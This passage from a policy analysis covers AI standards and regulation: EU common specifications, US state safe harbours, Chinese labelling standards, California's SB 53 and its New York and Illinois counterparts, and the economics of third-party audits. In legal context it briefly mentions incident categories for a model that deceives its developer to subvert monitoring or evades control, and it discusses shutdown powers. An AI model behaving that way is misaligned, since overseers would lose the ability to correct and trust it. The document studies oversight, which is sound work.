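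Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they put more pressure on companies that prefer another method. Article 41(5) requires such a company to "duly justify" that its own solution is at least as good. That can be difficult for a company with a new kind of system, because the specifications may measure something the system doesn't do.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) raises several objections in *Common Specifications*. National delegations, consumer groups and small businesses all have a place in drafting harmonised standards, but it is unclear who would draft common specifications or how open the process would be. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to build on international standards, but the Commission might ignore those standards or be unable to copy them. The Commission has also proposed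 extending common specifications, already included in ten product laws, to sixteen more, without an explicit requirement to try harmonised standards first.

The last objection doesn't apply to the AI Act, since Article 41 requires the Commission to try a harmonised standard first. CEN and CENELEC (2025) want future laws to use a model article, and they name the AI Act among the laws that already contain similar ones. Both bodies would lose influence if the Commission wrote more of the rules. The objection about openness is more serious, but it also applies to the standards bodies, which keep their working documents confidential. How much risk of discrimination to accept is partly a political question, and the Commission at least answers to the European Parliament. Common specifications would make sense for a narrow gap, such as what a system must log, if the Commission published its drafts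 and replied to comments.

The standardisation reform that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would clarify when it may use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

### Safe harbours and defences in American states

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares several ways American states have linked their AI laws to outside standards. Texas uses standards as the basis for a legal defence. Its AI law mainly bans harmful uses such as deliberate discrimination, and the state's attorney general enforces it. A company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or another recognised framework. The company has to prove this. The law does not require companies to follow NIST's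 guidance, but a company that follows neither it nor another recognised framework cannot use this defence if the attorney general sues.

Colorado's original AI Act required companies that used high-risk AI to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Following one also gave them a defence against the attorney general. In 2026 a state working group removed the references to outside standards from its proposed revision of the Act. Under that revision, companies could still follow NIST's framework, but the Act would no longer give them a defence for doing so.

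California and New York require large developers to disclose how they deal with outside standards, and Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to consider such standards in their risk management. These laws don't reward companies for following the standards.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further than Texas by protecting companies from product liability claims. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system according to industry best practice and send the state attorney general a data sheet on its training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. Companies that use the system but did not develop it would need only a risk management framework based on outside standards.

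Safe harbours give companies a reason to adopt a standard even if no regulator ever inspects them. They also give small companies a clearer target than "take reasonable care". But if a company follows the standard and its product still harms people, the victims may have no claim. This is hard to justify when the standard covers only management procedures.

Naming NIST's framework in a law also creates a practical problem. The framework is voluntary guidance without a pass mark, so a company and a prosecutor could reasonably disagree about whether the company complied. ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to use in law because it contains requirements that an auditor can check. Most of the state laws and bills also accept other "recognised" frameworks without naming them. A New York bill, S 1169, would let the attorney general decide which ones count, so companies would know before they end up in court.

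### Government contracts and negligence cases

A government buyer can make a standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. The supplier has to show that it complies, and the buyer can refuse payment or cancel if it doesn't. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance may also have to pay three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. A former employee brought the case, which shows how writing a standard into a contract can help people uncover breaches that inspectors miss.

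Standards can also affect a company that has not signed an agreement to follow them. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often let either side use an industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. In a case about a child's injury on a school playground, a South Carolina appeals court held in 2000 that evidence of industry standards is "often highly probative". A company might therefore have to explain to a jury why it skipped a test recommended by NIST.

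Following a standard doesn't guarantee that a company will win in court. Fryc cites a 2008 Tennessee case in which an infant died when a minivan seat collapsed backwards. The car maker had followed the applicable standards but knew of a remaining danger and didn't warn customers, and the state's supreme court upheld punitive damages. An AI developer that passed every standard test but ignored its own engineers' warnings would be in a similar position.

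Fryc argues that courts already use NIST's AI framework to define reasonable care, and that following recognised standards can decide most strict liability cases, in which the injured person needn't prove carelessness. The examples support a weaker conclusion, because they concern playgrounds, a cruise line and cars, and in them a standard is evidence that a jury may reject. Courts will probably treat AI standards the same way, but a developer can't yet know how much weight judges and juries will give them.

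### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

In China, the prefix of a national standard's number shows whether the standard is legally binding. GB marks a mandatory standard, and companies may not sell products or services that fall short of it. Companies can usually ignore a recommended standard, marked GB/T, unless a law or contract refers to it or they publicly claim to comply with it.

GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025. It requires visible or audible labels as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata, and it sets measurable requirements. For example, the height of the label's text on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, so a smaller label doesn't comply even if users would notice it.

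GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services, is a recommended standard that took effect two months later. It grew out of a 2024 technical document under which a tester had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. To be acceptable, an answer had to obey China's political censorship rules, among other things. The 2024 document also included an instruction for companies to use it for the security assessment they submit when registering a public chatbot with the authorities. A company that needs the regulator's approval has little reason to ignore its recommendations, so GB/T and GB standards differ less in practice than in law.

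The labelling standard shows that a government can quickly make a detailed technical text binding when it controls both the standard and the law. Making the text binding also makes any mistakes in it more harmful, because a company with a better labelling method must still use the official one.

### Which edition the law refers to

A law can refer to one dated edition of a standard or to whatever edition is current. The Commission cites dated editions. For example, its July 2026 decision on digital product passports names "EN 18216:2026" (European Commission, 2026). If CEN and CENELEC publish a new edition of EN 18286 in 2028, that edition won't bring the presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The Commission can give companies time to switch by keeping the old reference valid until a set date, as it did in a decision on general product safety (reproduced in the Norwegian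 legal database Europalov).

The Texas defence instead refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance. Legislators therefore don't have to amend the law each time NIST updates the guidance, but NIST can also change what a company has to prove in a Texas court without a vote by the legislature.

The constitutional objection is strongest when a private body writes the standard. If a law automatically adopts each new edition, an unelected committee can change other people's legal duties, and some of its members may work for companies that benefit. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Federal agencies now avoid the problem by adopting only the edition they have reviewed and excluding later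 revisions.

A public agency can still rely on private experts if it makes the final decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company helps run a federal telephone and internet subsidy, partly because the Federal Communications Commission remains in charge. An AI regulator could do the same by reviewing each new edition of a standard and adopting it through a short public procedure.

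The Texas law is less vulnerable than the coal law because NIST is a public agency and the law offers a defence but does not require companies to follow the guidance. But Texas also accepts other recognised frameworks, which may come from private bodies. If one of those bodies weakened its framework, more companies could qualify for the defence, and the people they harmed would have had no say in the change.

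### Public access to standards with legal effect

People can't easily obey a rule, or notice that someone else has broken it, if they have to pay to read it. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because people need to be able to read harmonised standards to find out whether a product complies.

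The 2024 ruling concerned requests for documents and didn't abolish copyright in standards. EN 18286 is still sold as a PDF, but anyone who asks the Commission for a copy can now rely on the ruling. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's unit for standards policy, interpreted the Court's rulings broadly. He said standards should be public, free and accessible, according to a summary from the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026).

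Standards bodies have a reasonable financial objection to free access, because sales of standards help pay for their work. CEN and CENELEC support "free readability" but insist on copyright, so people could read a standard without having the right to copy it. That would be enough for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the hiring company should have tested, but less useful to a researcher who wants to publish the test in full and show why it doesn't work.

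The dispute has already affected which standards the EU can use. Kommerskollegium reports that nobody had offered the Commission a harmonised standard based on an ISO or IEC text since March 2024, while the two organisations were in court against the Commission. This could cause problems for ISO/IEC 24970, the joint logging standard. If the EU can't cite international texts, its committees will have to write separate ones, and companies that sell worldwide may have to follow both.

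In 2023 a US federal appeals court ruled that copyright law allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards online for free after the government had made them part of the law. NIST's AI framework avoids this copyright problem because it is free to download, while ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001.

### When the law arrives before the standard

If a legal duty begins before anyone has written the standard for it, companies have to decide for themselves what the duty means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that their internal documents then tend to become the working definition of compliance. Suppose a government agency buys software that flags benefit claims for fraud, and the law requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. The supplier writes in its technical file that wrongly flagging 8% of honest claimants is acceptable. If some of the wrongly flagged claimants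 sue two years later, that file may be the only detailed account of what "appropriate" meant, so the court may start from it.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Just Security argues that the authority had no published limit on errors that would have forced it to stop earlier. A limit might have helped, but only if someone outside the authority had been checking the error rate. Officials also treated the families harshly after the software flagged them.

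American employment law shows how a specification can limit this freedom. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination in hiring but doesn't explain how to measure it. In 1978 federal agencies published guidelines that, as a rule of thumb, treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer's test passes 60% of men and 42% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer has to justify the test. The guidelines fit AI poorly because the agencies wrote them for paper tests, but they at least keep the employer from choosing the threshold.

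A provider's own definition doesn't bind a court, and Just Security accepts that some definitions will fail review. Providers also take a real risk when they guess what a vague law requires. But they choose the definition that a review starts from, and they usually know much more about the system than the person challenging that definition.

The EU has put this problem off for high-risk systems by postponing the duties. But the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without any harmonised standards, so providers rely on a code of practice or their own methods. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring providers to record their acceptable error rate, and their reasons for choosing it, before testing a system. Providers would still choose the rate, but they couldn't change it to fit the results.

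## Making companies' own safety frameworks enforceable by law

California's SB 53 also lets companies choose most of their own rules in a published safety framework, and then holds them to those rules. This approach falls between a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop at will, and a standard written by a public authority.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's code of practice is a stricter version of the same approach. California's may soon change, because a state report recommended in November 2026 that the state write some of the rules.

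### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the model is over the threshold.

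A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must write a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalty. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a framework.

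The framework deals only with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged a hundred users to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition.

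### What the framework must address

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
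- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

Most of the company's freedom comes from the words "describes how". It has to explain its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could write that it consults them "where appropriate". On standards, it might write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 for management and NIST's guidance for risk assessment, or only that it monitors relevant standards and adopts the useful ones. Both statements describe an approach, though neither gives the company anything like the EU's presumption of conformity.

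Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. They may weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company might therefore relax a testing rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June, and publish the new version and its justification at the end of the month. The wording arguably allows this, though a court might disagree, since the law also requires the company to follow the framework it has published.

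### What developers have to disclose

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

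Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A developer may not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the break-ins that alarmed officials in 2026 might not qualify as critical safety incidents.

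Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The requirement at least addresses the danger before release, which a rule about public launches would miss. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that companies may file paperwork that meets the requirement without improving anyone's understanding of the risks. This is a fair worry, and much depends on whether the office has people who can read the summaries critically.

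SB 53 can also turn voluntary federal guidance into a legal duty. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. After that, failing to meet the document's requirements violates California law, even if the document is not binding under federal law.

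Finally, the law protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

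### What legislators took out

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen lists other requirements that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

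Legislators also narrowed SB 53. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The July 2025 version would also have protected contractors who reported risks and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). None of these provisions are in the final law. In its September analysis, the committee linked changes to the bill to opponents' concerns.

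Losing the audits mattered most, because nobody now routinely checks whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### New York and Illinois

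New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) shows that the act closely follows California's law. Both use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and both require large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to produce transparency reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. In both states, the incident reports are exempt from public-records law.

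New York also assigns an office to administer the law. Large developers must register with it and share the cost of administration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the section gives the office no power to reject it because a model is unsafe, so the requirement only slightly resembles a licence. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also has a section on rulemaking authority, which might let officials fill in details without returning to the legislature. California's attorney general lost a similar power when legislators narrowed SB 53.

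Illinois went further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the first of the three to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeats California's ten framework subjects almost word for word. The law's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits that California dropped would have begun two years later.

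Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. The national standard seems the more accurate description for frontier models, because a developer can write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. The patchwork would become a problem if the states began to require different tests.

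### The EU's code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also starts with a framework that the company writes, but it gives the company much less freedom over the contents. A signatory must examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must set measurable risk levels, decide in advance which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

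The code sets shorter deadlines for some incidents than the American laws do. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Cybersecurity breaches count even if nobody is hurt, so the code covers incidents that SB 53 probably doesn't.

The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

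Signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the Commission, which concentrates on whether the company follows the code and may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has more choice of method, but it has the same duties under the AI Act, including evaluation, and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggests comparing those means with the code's measures and explaining any gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

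| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Underlying duties began in August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, as a presumption |
| Who chooses the tests | The company | The company, unless state rules say more | The company | The company, within the code's requirements |
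| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Routine outside check | None | None in the main duties | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office |

### Two frameworks and one untested model

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, each publish a framework under SB 53. Alder promises: "Before every release, we will measure how much the model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. We will not release it if their success rate more than doubles." Birch promises to "assess biological risks in a manner proportionate to the model's capabilities and consider the findings before release". Both then release equally capable models without running any biological tests.

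Alder's and Birch's models pose the same danger to the public, but Alder has broken the law and Birch has a good defence. Alder promised a test before every release and didn't run one, so the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A manager at Birch can say that the new model resembled the last one, that a short review was proportionate and that the company considered the result.

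SB 53 does limit what Birch can do. Birch's framework must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the attorney general could argue that a page of generalities doesn't comply. Birch also can't claim in its transparency report that it ran a biological test it didn't run, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it reports honestly, readers will learn that it relied on a short review.

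But SB 53 still gives companies a reason to promise less. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test, the expected penalty *p* applied to any company that skipped testing. Under SB 53, it applies mainly to a company that skips testing after promising to do it. Alder's lawyers may therefore suggest changing "we will measure" to "we may measure" in the next version. Alder would have to publish a justification, and customers might object, but its legal risk would fall without any change in its models.

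Vagueness also makes a company's employees less useful as a check. An Alder employee can report the missing test as a violation. A Birch employee may have no obvious violation to report, and would instead need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder to establish when nobody has run the test.

An Illinois auditor might not catch Birch either, because the audit checks compliance with the framework and the law's other requirements. The EU would treat the two companies more equally, because the AI Act itself requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. Both companies would probably be in breach whether or not they had signed the code. Birch could try to rely on the code's lighter treatment of similar models, but it would have to justify the comparison.

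### Why start with company frameworks

The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators didn't know in 2025 which tests to require. A company may write a vague framework to avoid responsibility, but vagueness can also honestly reflect its uncertainty. If Birch's scientists don't think any existing biological test works, a promise to run one before every release would mostly produce paperwork.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents the law as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Once several developers have published frameworks, officials can compare their thresholds and tests, and ask why one company tests for a risk that another ignores. Incident reports can then show which safeguards failed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly argues that disclosure can provide information that later AI policy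 will need. On this view, Alder and Birch are both useful, because legislators can see from Alder what a precise rule might look like and from Birch which gap to close.

This works only if the information is good and reaches people who can use it. California's approach is called "trust but verify", a name Bommasani and colleagues introduced, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are also confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid identifying the company involved. There are good reasons not to publish the details of a security failure, but independent researchers will see much less of the evidence than the defence of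 SB 53 seems to depend on.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the order asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism but didn't require one. The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

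The report challenges the basic design of SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent parties test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. If the baseline required a biological test before release, Alder and Birch would both have broken it.

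Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the state requires a particular test, it takes on the scientific problem that SB 53 left to companies. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state standards would refer to national and international ones, but few of those yet specify what result a frontier model must achieve. The baseline's scope is also unclear. The governor's summary refers to "all AI companies", which would be a big change from SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from most of its duties.

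Several of the other proposals revive ideas that legislators had dropped. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act. Such an order could work well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A mistaken order could also cut off hospitals or other customers that depend on the system. The law would need to specify who can give the order, what evidence they need and how quickly a court can review it.

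The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, covering more kinds of incidents, and protecting contractors and former employees who raise concerns. These changes don't depend on agreement about how to measure a model's dangers, so they are the easiest to defend now. Its proposals on licensing auditors would take more work.

The newest idea is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI calling this a ban, but the governor's summary describes a power that the state could use to limit the practice. If "without human input" means no human at all, a company could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each step. The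 report proposes that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is a sensible place to start, because officials can't set a meaningful limit without knowing the current level.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", takes office in January and has promised to move quickly.

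### The Carnegie report on implementation

Eight days before the state report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. They advise treating early implementation decisions as important policy choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information.

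How much detail a framework must contain bears directly on Birch. If the attorney general said that a framework must name its tests and thresholds to comply, California could discourage vague promises without passing another law. But SB 53 gives the attorney general no general power to write binding rules about frameworks, so a company could challenge this reading in court. Published guidance would still help, since most companies would probably rather add the detail than become the test case.

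The two reports agree more than their different approaches suggest. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement. The main difference is that they try to make the existing design work, while the state report would add underlying state standards.

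Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that companies favour the Carnegie approach over the state's. Cuéllar, speaking for Anthropic, also welcomed the state report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

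California could combine the two approaches by setting minimum commitments for every framework, without yet prescribing the tests. Each company would have to name a test for each catastrophic risk, run it before release and state in advance which result would stop the release. Birch could still choose an easy test, and outside experts could criticise it for that, but it could no longer skip testing and say it had followed its framework.

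## Checking compliance through auditors and evaluators

If California required every developer to name and run a biological test, someone would still have to check that they had. Illinois has assigned this kind of checking to outside auditors from 2028, and the six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026. How much those auditors discover will depend on what question they are trying to answer, who pays them and what the company lets them see.

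### Four kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for at least four different checks. Alder, the invented developer, promised not to release a model that more than doubles untrained people's success at planning a biological attack. Suppose Alder reports that 10% of people succeed without its new model and 15% with it.

An auditor could confirm that Alder has a written testing procedure and a manager in charge of it. With more time, the auditor could read dated records and interview staff to find out whether Alder followed the procedure and tested the version it later released. But Alder could pass both checks even if the 15% figure is wrong. If an evaluator repeated the test, showed the participants how to use the model properly, and found that 24% succeeded, the model would fail Alder's own rule. Even if 15% is right, somebody has to decide whether that is safe enough, which is partly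 a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

| Question | What the checker needs | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a process? | Policies and other documents | An auditor |
| Did it follow the process? | Staff, dated records and computer logs | An auditor |
| Are its test results correct? | The model itself, often without its safeguards, plus the raw results and scoring method | An evaluator |
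| Is the model safe enough? | All of the above, sometimes the weights, and a stated limit on risk | A regulator or other decision-maker, with an evaluator's help |

Outsiders can find some faults by using a product. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the company's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Dangerous knowledge is harder to find this way, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a lot of information about them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that evaluators who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems they could find by examining or retraining the model. Developers reasonably worry that giving outsiders the weights makes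 theft easier. One compromise is for evaluators to work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay there.

Full access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the digital rights group CDT, notes that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Alder could reasonably question whether the evaluator's 24% is more accurate than its own 15%.

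### An audit from start to finish

An audit starts with criteria, the statements that the auditor compares with the company's conduct. The most common problem is criteria too vague to violate. Birch, the developer that promised only "proportionate" testing, could get a clean report without running a biological test. A reader can spot vague criteria when the report is full of words like "reasonable" and has no pass mark.

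The company and the auditor then agree on the scope of the audit. The company might leave out models that only its own staff use, or evaluation environments where a model could reach the internet. A good report lists what the auditor didn't examine.

The company being audited usually chooses the auditor and agrees on a fee. It may prefer a firm with a reputation for mild reports, or one that already sells it consulting. Outsiders should be suspicious if a company changes auditors soon after a critical report.

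Auditors often get inadequate access because the company controls it. They may get redacted documents, a weaker version of the model or only a few days to work. Phrases such as "management informed us" in an audit report suggest that the auditor had to take the company's word. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the law require developers to give evaluators an unredacted risk report, their most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Such a law would prevent a developer from offering an evaluator only its public chatbot.

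An auditor can make the mistake of letting the company choose which evidence to sample. If Alder picks 50 test records to show, it will probably pick the tidy ones, so the auditor should choose the 50 at random from the full log. A report that doesn't say how the auditor chose the sample deserves less trust.

Audit findings tend to soften between the draft and the final report, as when a missing test becomes an "opportunity for improvement". A reassuring summary followed by worrying details suggests that this has happened. Illinois makes softening findings harder by requiring the report to describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the law, and by requiring the lead auditor to sign it.

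In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report, but the public sees only a high-level summary published by the company. The company can leave the worst parts out of that summary, and outsiders may not notice unless an official objects. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their own reviews and could criticise the developer's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information.

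Finally, the auditor should return by a set date to check whether the company has fixed each problem. Without this check, the same problems may turn up again in the next year's audit.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay private firms to audit their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

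Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, one of the pollutants, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The effect held for auditors who worked under both systems, so the new rules hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. Plants audited under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

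The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. AI audits would also be harder to check than chimney readings, which a technician can repeat, because two evaluators may honestly disagree about a model. But the possibility of honest disagreement also makes it easier for an AI auditor to favour a client without getting caught.

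The history of credit-rating agencies suggests that evaluators can become more lenient when the companies they evaluate pay them. These agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match, mostly for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer.

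Decades later, the same agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of mortgage securities. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models and an unexpected housing crash explain part of this, so the downgrades are weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the comparison from the 1970s. They do show that a valuable reputation wasn't enough to keep the agencies careful.

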